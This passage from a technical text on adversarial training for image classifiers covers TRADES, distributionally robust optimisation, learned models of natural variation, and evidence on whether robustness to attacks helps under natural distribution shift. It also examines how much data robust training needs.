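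The trade-off does not always occur. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) find one in each of three settings with unlimited data, but it vanishes for linear classifiers on two classes with bell-shaped distributions when the attack's size is measured by straight-line distance. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples.

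Whether dropping weak features helps under distribution shift depends on which features differ at the new hospital. The model may do better without weak features that come from staining, but dropping those that come from the tissue and look the same everywhere lowers accuracy with no benefit.

### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective trains only on altered images, so the budget is the only way to control how much clean accuracy the model gives up. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a separate control. It starts from a simple identity:

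$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change could flip. If a model gets 10 of 100 patches wrong and an attack could flip another 30, its robust error is 40%. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x')\big)$$

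The first term is the ordinary ERM loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far a permitted change can move the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. In practice $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The true label appears only in the first term, so unlabelled images can contribute to the second. (Zhang and colleagues write the trade-off parameter $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.)

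TRADES again uses PGD for the search, but first adds a little random noise to the image. Without the noise, the search would start at $x' = x$, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient there is also zero, so the search would never begin.

When $\beta$ is zero, only ERM remains. When it is very large, the easiest way to lower the loss is to make the same prediction for every input. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both extremes with inputs spread evenly along a line, where the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe's edge, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. Always answering "positive" gives an error of 50% on both measures. As $\beta$ grows, TRADES moves from the first classifier towards the second.

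On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 increased robust accuracy to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.7%. The second increase in $\beta$ added about a third as much robust accuracy as the first and lowered clean accuracy slightly more.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues still used TRADES in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with ten PGD steps, a $\beta$ of 5 and the same budget of 8. With far more data and computing, they reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. From a small study, they also estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly because the rest no longer match their original labels, so some of the model's errors at this budget may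 be reasonable answers.

### From single images to whole distributions

Adversarial training alters images one at a time, whereas distribution shift changes the whole population of images. Distributionally robust optimisation connects the two. It trains against the worst distribution $P$ within a set distance $\rho$ of the source distribution $P_S$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\; W(P,\,P_S) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

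*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance for $W$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change to the examples that turns one distribution into the other, where an engineer chooses the function $c(x', x)$ that measures the size of the change from $x$ to $x'$. If the fifth hospital's distribution lies within $\rho$ of the source, its expected loss can't exceed the worst-case loss.

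The limit applies to the average change. If the transport cost is the size of the change and $\rho$ is 0.1, the worst distribution might change every image by 0.1, or change one image in ten by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. Mehrabi and colleagues note that a version of the Wasserstein distance that limits the largest change instead of the average reproduces the fixed budget per image. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a special case.

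Distributions within $\rho$ of the source can include images that never appeared in it, which importance weighting can't supply. However, Sinha and colleagues usually set the cost of changing a label to infinity so that only inputs can change. Every distribution in the neighbourhood then has the same class proportions as the source, which excludes label shift.

Searching over all nearby distributions sounds hopeless, but Sinha and colleagues replace the strict limit with a penalty $\gamma$ on distance. They show that the problem then reduces to a separate search for each example:

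$$\max_{x'} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) - \gamma\, c(x', x) \Big]$$

Training alternates between gradient steps on the image that raise this quantity and updates to the weights. This is much like PGD, but with a penalty instead of the projection. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the altered image closer to the original.

Their method offers a guarantee that PGD lacks. If $\gamma$ is large compared with the curvature of the loss as a function of the input, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which gradient steps reliably find. They can then compute an upper limit on the worst-case loss. But the guarantee requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU, and it holds only for small to moderate changes. Sinha and colleagues aimed mainly at imperceptible changes, whereas a new stain is plainly visible.

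To cover natural changes, an engineer has to alter the shape of the set of allowed changes as well as its size, which the budget controls. Covering a stain that darkens every pixel by 30 shades requires a budget of at least 30, but that budget also allows countless changes that blur or erase the cells. Mądry and colleagues point out that if every pixel can change by more than half its range, an attack can turn any image uniformly grey.

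### Measuring change in features

One option is to measure distance by what the network computes from an image. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, keep the penalty form but define the cost through the output $g(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer:

$$c(x', x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|g(x') - g(x)\big\|^2$$

Adding colour to a grey image changes many pixels a lot, but the penalty is small if the features barely change. In the digit experiments, each round trains the model for 100 updates, then alters copies of the training images with 15 gradient steps and adds them to the dataset alongside the originals, with the same labels. After one or more rounds, the model trains on the combined dataset.

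This method needs only labelled images from a single source domain. Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, and accuracy rose on three sets of digits that looked quite different but fell on a fourth that closely resembled the source. The right value of $\gamma$ depends on how much the target differs from the source, which can't be determined from source data alone. To work around this, they train seven models with different values of $\gamma$ and use whichever is most confident about each new image, although confidence may be unreliable under distribution shift.

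The method estimates which changes are likely from features the network learned on the source data. If every source slide has the same stain, the network has had no examples from which to learn that stain is irrelevant. The penalty also doesn't directly limit changes to the pixels, so an altered image may not look like anything a scanner would produce.

It is also possible to skip the images and perturb the features themselves. Volpi and colleagues use this form in their analysis, where the search becomes

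$$\max_{z} \Big[ L(z,\, y) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|z - z_0\|^2 \Big]$$

with $z_0$ as the original feature vector. This is equivalent to the search over images if some image exists for every possible $z$. To a first approximation, the worst $z$ is $z_0$ plus the gradient of the loss divided by $\gamma$.

Each search step then involves only the layers above the features. A hospital with a frozen foundation model could compute its features once and train only a small classifier on perturbed versions of them. With a linear classifier and a fixed budget per feature, this is the same setup as the strong-and-weak example. The method needs no data beyond the labelled source data, but nobody can look at a feature vector and judge whether a real slide could produce it.

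### Learning what natural change looks like

Another way to define the set is to learn it from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses what he calls models of natural variation. Such a model is a network $G(x, \delta)$ that takes an image and a few settings $\delta$ and returns the same scene under different conditions. For road photographs, $\delta$ might control the amount of snow or the brightness of the light. Adversarial training then searches over the settings:

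$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(G(x_i, \delta)),\, y_i\big)$$

The set $\Delta$ can include very large pixel changes, such as a whole field turning white, while excluding most changes that would never occur.

Training $G$ requires examples of the change. For snow, that means images with and without it. These need no class labels, and with suitable methods they don't have to show the same scenes. For the Dutch hospital slides, Robey learned the transformations from images of the training hospitals with MUNIT, an image-translation network. The transformations meant to represent a fifth hospital are therefore based on how the three training hospitals differ from one another. This will work best if the fifth hospital's stain varies in a similar way. Relying on differences between the training hospitals also makes the method less distinct from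 domain generalisation.

An engineer with unlabelled slides from the fifth hospital could train $G$ on those instead, but that would be a form of domain adaptation. Robey also reuses learned models on new datasets, which would help when there are examples of a change for one task but not another.

A learned model such as $G$ can introduce errors that a limit on pixel changes would rule out. If tumours are more common in one hospital's images than in another's, $G$ may learn to alter the tissue along with the stain. The classifier would then train on healthy-looking patches with the label "tumour".

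## Does adversarial training help against shifts that no attacker made?

On most natural shifts, adversarial training leaves accuracy close to ERM's or lowers it. It looks most promising on mild corruptions such as noise, and does worst when a correlation in the source data no longer holds in the target data. A few studies report clear gains, though it isn't always obvious that the adversarial component produced them. Accuracy here means accuracy on unattacked inputs, unless the text calls it robust accuracy.

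### Corrupted images

Among natural shifts, noise and blur most resemble an attack, since both change many pixels slightly. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies such corruptions to ImageNet photographs.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models. They trained ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 with ten different budgets each. Five were the per-pixel budgets described above. The other five were total budgets, which limit the straight-line length of the whole change, so an attack can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

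Accuracy on corrupted images stayed at a roughly constant fraction of clean accuracy across all the models. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so it should lower accuracy on corrupted images too. With a per-pixel budget of 8, ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 75.8% to 54.5%, which implies a similar proportional drop, of more than a quarter, on corrupted ones. With a budget of 0.5, clean accuracy was 73.7%, so the implied drop is much smaller.

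Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*, found that adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget, chosen with corruptions in mind, improved accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It also beat plain augmentation with random noise, because a network trained on noise of one strength tends to overfit to that strength. Its gains added to those of more elaborate augmentation methods.

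AdvProp, a method from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), addresses the loss of clean accuracy in another way. The network trains on both clean and altered images but keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, and after training it uses only the statistics from clean images. This raised accuracy on ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs. Both results suggest that adversarial training can work as augmentation against corruptions if the engineer accepts that the model won't withstand strong attacks.

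### New styles and new sites

Changes of style or site are usually much larger than image noise. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several domains, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested them on an unseen one. Adversarial training used a per-pixel budget of 2, five PGD steps, and a loss that weighted clean and altered images equally. The table shows accuracy on clean images from the unseen domain.

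| Dataset and shift | ERM | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 80.2 | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| Office-Home (household objects in different styles) | 58.9 | 52.2 | 48.5 |
| VLCS (photographs from different collections) | 74.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps in new places) | 44.1 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| Hospital slides (Camelyon17) | 93.6 | 91.4 | 90.5 |

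ERM did best in every row, although the differences on hospital slides are within the variation between runs. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that accuracy held up on those slides because a change of hospital resembles a change in pixels, but this is hard to see in the numbers.

 Adversarial training cost 2.2 points at the source hospitals and 2.1 at the new one, so it gave no special protection against the move. A new stain also changes colours by far more than two shades. (ERM's 93.6% is well above the 70.3% that Koh and colleagues measured, probably in large part because these networks were pretrained and learned from four hospitals instead of three.)

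Other studies find smaller losses. *DAFT* (Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues, 2022) compared ERM with adversarial training on five datasets, including the first four in the table. Adversarial training lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 3.1 points for the four larger of its five networks. The smallest network's apparent gain of two points comes from a Terra Incognita figure that looks like a misprint. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 82.0% for adversarial training and 81.5% for ERM on PACS, and 42.6% for both on Terra Incognita.

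Adversarial training lowers accuracy on Terra Incognita by 17 points in one study, by about one point in another and not at all in a third. Differences in the perturbation budget probably explain much of this variation. Alhamoud and colleagues fixed theirs in advance because they wanted a defence against attacks, whereas Nasery and colleagues tuned their settings for accuracy on unseen domains. Tuning can shrink the budget towards zero, and at zero adversarial training is the same as ERM. Matching ERM's accuracy after tuning is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training is harmless, and no evidence that it helps.

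The methods that search over whole distributions fared no better. Xin and colleagues tested Sinha and colleagues' method and got 80.4% on PACS and only 26.1% on Terra Incognita. The feature-based version by Volpi and colleagues reached 80.2% and 41.2%, respectively. It had raised accuracy on several sets of digits, but not on these photographs and drawings.

Nasery and colleagues used the same random crops, flips and colour changes with every method, so their comparison tests whether searching for the worst change adds anything to ordinary augmentation. In most cases the search did not help with style and site shifts.

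### Broken correlations

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the source data but isn't part of what the label means. If most photographs of ducks show water, a classifier can do well by recognising water, but that cue fails when the duck is on a lawn.

ObjectNet tests models on photos that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained models kept a smaller fraction of their clean accuracy on ObjectNet than ordinary models did, unlike on ImageNet-C. They conclude that adversarial training makes models rely more on spurious features.

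The ratio doesn't fully control for differences in clean accuracy. Suppose every model lost 40 points on ObjectNet. A model with 76% clean accuracy would keep 47% of it, and one with 55% would keep only 27%, even if both used the same cues. A better baseline would be ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy as the adversarially trained ones. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so the background may not cause the whole drop.

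Swapping backgrounds gives more direct evidence. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. The fall in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model relies on the background matching the object. Nine of the ten models adversarially trained with a total budget lost more accuracy than the ordinary model of the same size, but only five of the ten with a per-pixel budget did. The ResNet-50 with the largest total budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

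Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds, gave similar results. The bird appears on its matching background in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new last layer on its features. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds grew for all ten models trained with a total budget and for six of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget.

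### Why a robust model may lean on the background

In the earlier linear example, adversarial training made a classifier drop its weak features and keep the strong one. If the strongest feature that remains is the background, this can make the classifier less accurate under a shift. Moayeri and colleagues show that a model may also come to rely on the background just because this makes an attack less effective.

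They study a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. Let $\sigma^2$ be its ordinary expected squared error. Under attack, the expected squared error becomes

$$(1 - c^2)\,\sigma^2 + \big(c\,\sigma + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_*\big)^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{2/\pi}$$

Here $\|\theta\|_*$ is the most that an attack with a budget of 1 can move the prediction. When $\epsilon = 0$, the expression is $\sigma^2$. As the budget grows, it becomes worth accepting a somewhat larger ordinary error to get weights that are harder to exploit.

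Suppose a model uses one object feature $x_o$ and one background feature $x_b$, and that the two are always equal in the source. Any weights that add up to 1 then give the same prediction. With a total budget, an attack can move that prediction by

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\theta_o^2 + \theta_b^2}$$

If all the weight is on the object, an attack can change the prediction by up to $\epsilon$. If the weight is split equally between the object and the background, the limit is about $0.71\,\epsilon$, because the attack has to divide its budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model toward the split. This does no harm in the source, but in a target where backgrounds are random, half of the prediction comes from an irrelevant feature.

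Under a per-pixel budget, by contrast, an attack can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$ at once. The prediction then moves by $\epsilon(|\theta_o| + |\theta_b|)$, which is $\epsilon$ for any positive weights that sum to one, so adding the background feature does not help. It does help if the background feature has a larger scale. If $x_b = 3x_o$, a weight of one third on the background alone gives the same prediction, and an attack can move it by only $\epsilon/3$. This fits the weaker and less consistent results for per-pixel budgets in the experiments.

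Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. It treats object and background as separate features, which works for a lawn behind a duck but less well for the duck's colour. It also doesn't explain why some models with a per-pixel budget relied less on the background than ordinary models did.

In a small experiment, Nasery and colleagues placed images of shoes and tops on coloured backgrounds. The colour predicted the class almost perfectly in training but was random in the test. After ordinary training (ERM), 2 of the network's 32 features tracked shape closely. After adversarial training 8 did, yet accuracy under the shift was 58%, against 60% for ERM. Nasery and colleagues suggest that the new shape features were less closely tied to shape than the two that ERM had found.

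Xin and colleagues tested adversarial training on two datasets in which correlations from the training data don't hold at test time. One contains digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain, and the other, NICO, shows objects in unfamiliar contexts. Adversarial training scored 57.9% on the digits and 70.5% on NICO, slightly below the 58.5% and 72.1% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

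One proposed method uses a single perturbation for all the images in a training domain instead of a separate one for each image. The shared perturbation is meant to capture only what the images have in common, such as green grass, and not the animals' varied shapes. This raised accuracy on the coloured digits to 68.4%. On NICO it reached 72.6%, a gain of half a point with a standard deviation of 1.7, and on PACS and Terra Incognita it added 0.5 and 0.1 points. In a separate test with matching backgrounds in the training images and random ones in the test images, it scored 72.6% against ERM's 71.9%. The only large gain was therefore on an artificial dataset. The method also requires knowing which domain each training image came from.

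### Two cases where it helped

Nasery and colleagues argue that ordinary training already learns many useful features but combines them badly. As evidence, they took a camera-trap classifier with about 50% accuracy on new locations and retrained only its last layer on a mix of source and target images, which raised accuracy to 67.1%. When no target data is available, their method therefore trains the whole network normally and then applies adversarial training to only the last layer.

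On PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, this raised the average accuracy of the large network ResNet-152 from 78.4% to 79.9%. Adversarial training of the entire network gave 78.5%. The slightly smaller ResNet-101 started at an average of 76.5%, which this raised to 77.9% and adversarial training of the entire network lowered to 72.0%.

The complete method, DAFT, adds distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's class probabilities. The teacher is a ResNet-152 with an adversarially trained last layer. When that teacher misclassifies a training image, the student learns from an ordinary teacher instead. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains across five datasets.

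| Student network | ERM | Full adversarial training | Ordinary distillation | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 64.3 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 68.3 |

For ResNet-50, DAFT gains 4.3 points over ERM. Distillation from an ordinary teacher accounts for 1.9 of those points, so the remaining 2.4 are a fairer estimate of what the adversarial part and the second teacher add together. For ResNet-152, the two together add only half a point.

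The other positive result is in audio classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings that mostly feature one bird close to the microphone and tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor sensors, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise. They measured average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks clips containing a species above clips without it, and averaged it over species.

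Adversarial training raised the mean score across seven test sites from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain was in the Amazon, from 0.25 to 0.32. The baseline was already trained with strong augmentation, including background noise, masked frequencies and mixed recordings, so augmentation isn't an obvious explanation for the gain.

The size of the perturbation may not explain the gain either. On the site used to choose the perturbation budget, the two networks scored 0.47 and 0.49 without adversarial training and 0.56 and 0.59 with the best budget. With a budget a hundred times smaller than the one chosen, they reached 0.53 and 0.56, about two thirds of the gain. A perturbation that small can hardly resemble wind. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training and penalises unstable predictions. Heinrich and colleagues switched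 all of these parts on or off together, so one of the other parts may account for much of the gain.

The results call for caution for other reasons too. Heinrich and colleagues trained each model five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the results have no error bars. They also chose the budget using labelled outdoor recordings, which resemble the target. The gains depend on the measure as well. At one site in the Sierra Nevada, the first network's average precision rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.47, but the share of clips in which its top prediction was correct fell from 61% to 53%.

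Gains tended to be larger at sites that differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's features, but with seven sites, even the higher figure could be due to chance.

### Does robustness to attacks survive a shift?

A developer who wants adversarial training for its original purpose, defending against attacks, needs to know whether the protection still works in a new domain. Alhamoud and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the same budget of 2. For ERM it was below 2% everywhere. The table gives the results for ordinary adversarial training. Its last two columns give robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions that survive an attack.

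| Dataset | Robust accuracy, source | Robust accuracy, target | Correct predictions that survive, source | Correct predictions that survive, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0 | 56.7 | 82% | 75% |
| Office-Home | 52.3 | 34.0 | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8 | 47.1 | 74% | 68% |
| Terra Incognita | 52.9 | 4.0 | 74% | 14% |
| Hospital slides | 83.3 | 61.0 | 87% | 67% |

On the first three datasets, most of the protection carries over, and robust accuracy falls largely because clean accuracy does. At the new hospital, clean accuracy barely falls, but a third of the correct predictions no longer remain correct under attack. On Terra Incognita, almost none of the protection remains. A developer who measured robust accuracy only on source data could not have predicted this, since Terra Incognita's source figure is slightly higher than Office-Home's.

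TRADES was more robust than ordinary adversarial training on every source and every target, reaching 67.6% at the new hospital. *OODRobustBench* (2023) reports the same pattern across several hundred robust models. Robust accuracy drops severely under natural shifts, but models with higher robust accuracy on source data generally have higher robust accuracy on the target too.

It is hard to predict how much robustness will carry over to a new domain. Alhamoud and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. For pixel changes, the average guaranteed size fell by only about 6% in unseen domains on PACS, but by about four times as much at the new hospital. Visual similarity was a poor predictor, since guarantees against shifting and rescaling an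 image carried over best to photographs, the PACS domain that looked least like its source domains.

### Combining both remedies

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The adversarially trained model's clean accuracy on Terra Incognita was 27.5%, so its robust accuracy there could not have been higher, however stable its predictions were. Domain adaptation might raise clean accuracy, and adversarial training might then bring robust accuracy closer to it.

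Robust unsupervised domain adaptation tries to do both. The difficulty is that adversarial training normally needs a correct label for each altered image, and the target images have none. One solution is to borrow the stability term from TRADES, which doesn't use labels. The objective then looks like this:

$$L_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{align}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x_j^{T}),\, f_\theta(x_j^{T} + \delta_j)\big)$$

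The second term aligns source and target features, for example with DANN or MMD. The third is the TRADES penalty, averaged over $m$ target images. Alternatively, one can adapt a model in the usual way, use it to pseudo-label the target images, and run adversarial training on the pseudo-labeled images.

Neither method separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. If the adapted model labels 80 of 100 target patches correctly, perfectly successful adversarial training on its labels would make all 100 predictions resistant to attack, including the 20 wrong ones. The combination also keeps the alignment errors that domain adaptation makes under label shift and the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training.

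The combined method also gives up the main practical advantage of adversarial training, which is that one run can serve every target. It usually needs a new run for each target, with an attack search at every step. For a hospital worried only about a new stain, that is a lot of extra computation to protect against an attacker who may not exist.

The combination looks more promising when target labels are available. Alhamoud and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Salman and colleagues, in which adversarially pretrained networks did better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning on a new task. The robust features had apparently been useful all along, but the model needed labelled examples to learn to use them. Those gains were in clean accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning may not preserve the resistance to attacks.

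## How much data does adversarial training need?

Adversarial training needs no target data, but it needs a lot of source data. Reaching a given robust accuracy usually takes far more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy. Many of the extra images don't need human labels, and on CIFAR-10 most of them can be synthetic.

### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple case with two classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d$ features:

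$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

The vector $\theta$ holds the average feature values of the positive class, $z$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise.

Suppose tumour patches are the positive class, there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 5. A single feature then indicates the right class only 58% of the time. But a linear classifier that uses one labelled tumour patch as its weights gets fewer than one new patch in 10,000 wrong. On a new tumour patch, the signal in all the features adds up to a margin of about 10,000, while the noise typically moves the margin by about 2,600.

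An attack that can change each feature by 0.25 lowers the margin by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights learned from one labelled patch are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4, so the attack lowers the margin by about 10,200, enough to flip a typical answer. If the weights were the true averages, each of size 1, the margin would fall by only 2,500. Averaging four labelled patches halves the noise, and the attack then removes about 5,400 of the typical margin of 10,000. Four patches are therefore enough for robust accuracy here, while one is enough for ordinary accuracy.

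The gap grows with the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, which keeps the ordinary task just easy enough to learn from one example with an error of at most 1%. An average of $n$ examples has noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each feature, and the attack succeeds if $\epsilon$ times that noise exceeds the signal. Robustness therefore takes roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$ examples, so the number needed grows as

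$$n \;\propto\; \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With 100 million features and a $\sigma$ of 50, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but simple averaging needs more than a hundred examples to withstand the same attack.

A better algorithm can't avoid most of this data requirement. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as always giving one answer. The proof treats $\theta$ as random. After $n$ examples, the best guess for $\theta$ is a vector $\bar z$, whose entries are small because a few noisy examples contain little information about any one feature. If no entry is larger than $\epsilon$ in magnitude, an attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only those $n$ examples, the two altered classes are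 indistinguishable, so no classifier can separate them. Without the attack, a classifier can still be accurate because it combines weak evidence from thousands of features.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't imply that robustness on CIFAR-10 takes 55 times as many images, even though 55 is about the square root of the 3,072 input values in each image. The growth with $d$ also depends on the noise growing with $d$, which may not happen when someone scans a slide at a higher resolution.

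The attacker in this proof makes the same change to every positive input, whichever classifier it faces. The bound therefore also covers a distribution shift that moves the class averages by that fixed amount, without anyone attacking individual images. But such a shift would have to push tumour and healthy patches in opposite directions and cancel exactly what a classifier could learn from the training examples. A stain that darkens both kinds of tissue does neither, so the bound describes the worst shift of a given size and is little guide to a typical one.

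### When the gap disappears

In Schmidt and colleagues' other case, every feature is either +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for 1% ordinary error, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one example for both low ordinary error and robustness. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so a feature that an attack lowers from 1 to 0.6 returns to 1.

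MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, comes close to this case because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Schmidt and colleagues found that a network with thresholds built into its first layer needed far fewer MNIST training images to become robust. The thresholds made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. Stained tissue has continuous shades of colour, so it probably behaves more like CIFAR-10.

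The need for extra data therefore depends on the kind of data and what the engineer knows about it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building more prior knowledge into a network could reduce the number of examples it needs. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and concluded that robust models need more samples, especially when inputs have many dimensions. They warn that most theory uses simple artificial distributions and most experiments use only images.

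### The gap on real photographs

Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. It reached nearly perfect robust accuracy on those images but only 47% on the test images, where its clean accuracy was about 87%. Much of the robustness it learned evidently did not carry over to new images.

They also trained networks on random subsets of three datasets. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

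Longer training can make the problem worse. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Stopping near the peak gave much of the improvement that researchers had credited to newer training methods. To find the peak, engineers have to set aside some labelled images and regularly test the model on adversarial versions of them during training.

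This doesn't prove that more data would close the gap. Tsipras and colleagues give an example with strong and weak features in which robust and clean accuracy conflict even with unlimited data. The best way to find out how much of the problem comes from a shortage of images is to train on more images.

### Adding unlabelled images

Labelled images are expensive, so researchers first tried adding unlabelled ones. In 2019, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to pseudo-label a larger unlabelled set, and ran adversarial training on both. This raised robust accuracy considerably.

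The earlier example helps explain why. One labelled patch is enough to train a classifier that is almost always right on unattacked patches. That classifier can label many more, and averaging these patches removes the noise that the attack exploits. Robustness therefore takes many patches, but a pathologist needs to label only a few.

This is self-training again, but under easier conditions, because the extra images come from the source, where the classifier works best. The Dutch ERM classifier would mislabel about 7% of new patches from its own hospitals, compared with about 30% from the fifth hospital. The full Dutch collection also has 950 slides without tumour outlines, which this method can use. The method would still copy any systematic mistake in the pseudo-labels.

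### Adding generated images

Engineers can produce as many new training images as they want with an image generator. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, some of them with a million generated images. They varied network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Generated data, the choice of loss and network size appeared to matter most for robust accuracy. Results depended heavily on details such as whether the loss was TRADES when networks trained without generated images, but adding those images made such details matter less and network size matter more.

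Extra compute alone improved robust accuracy very little. Among the best networks at each compute level, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.02$, which would raise 50% to about 51%.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the number of generated images never went above a million. Debenedetti and colleagues also couldn't reproduce an earlier result with the same recipe, getting 59.9% where the original paper had reported 63.6%. They suspect such methods are sensitive to small details of the set-up. If so, those details could explain some of the differences between published methods.

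Bartoldson and colleagues used far more images, from 5 million to 100 million per network when estimating the trends, and measured the effect of image quality as well. Their measure of quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the means and covariances of a standard network's features on real and generated images, much as CORAL compares two domains. A perfect match gives an FID of 0. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

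$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects $E$. Bartoldson and colleagues let both $B$ and $E$ vary with the quality of the generated images, and in their fit $E$ is lower when the images are better.

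The fit implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had used. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images and gained about one point of robust accuracy. Their best network reached 73.7% after training on about 500 million images, drawn from the CIFAR-10 training set and 300 million distinct generated images, or 6,000 for each real one. Its training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, partly because every step includes a search for an attack.

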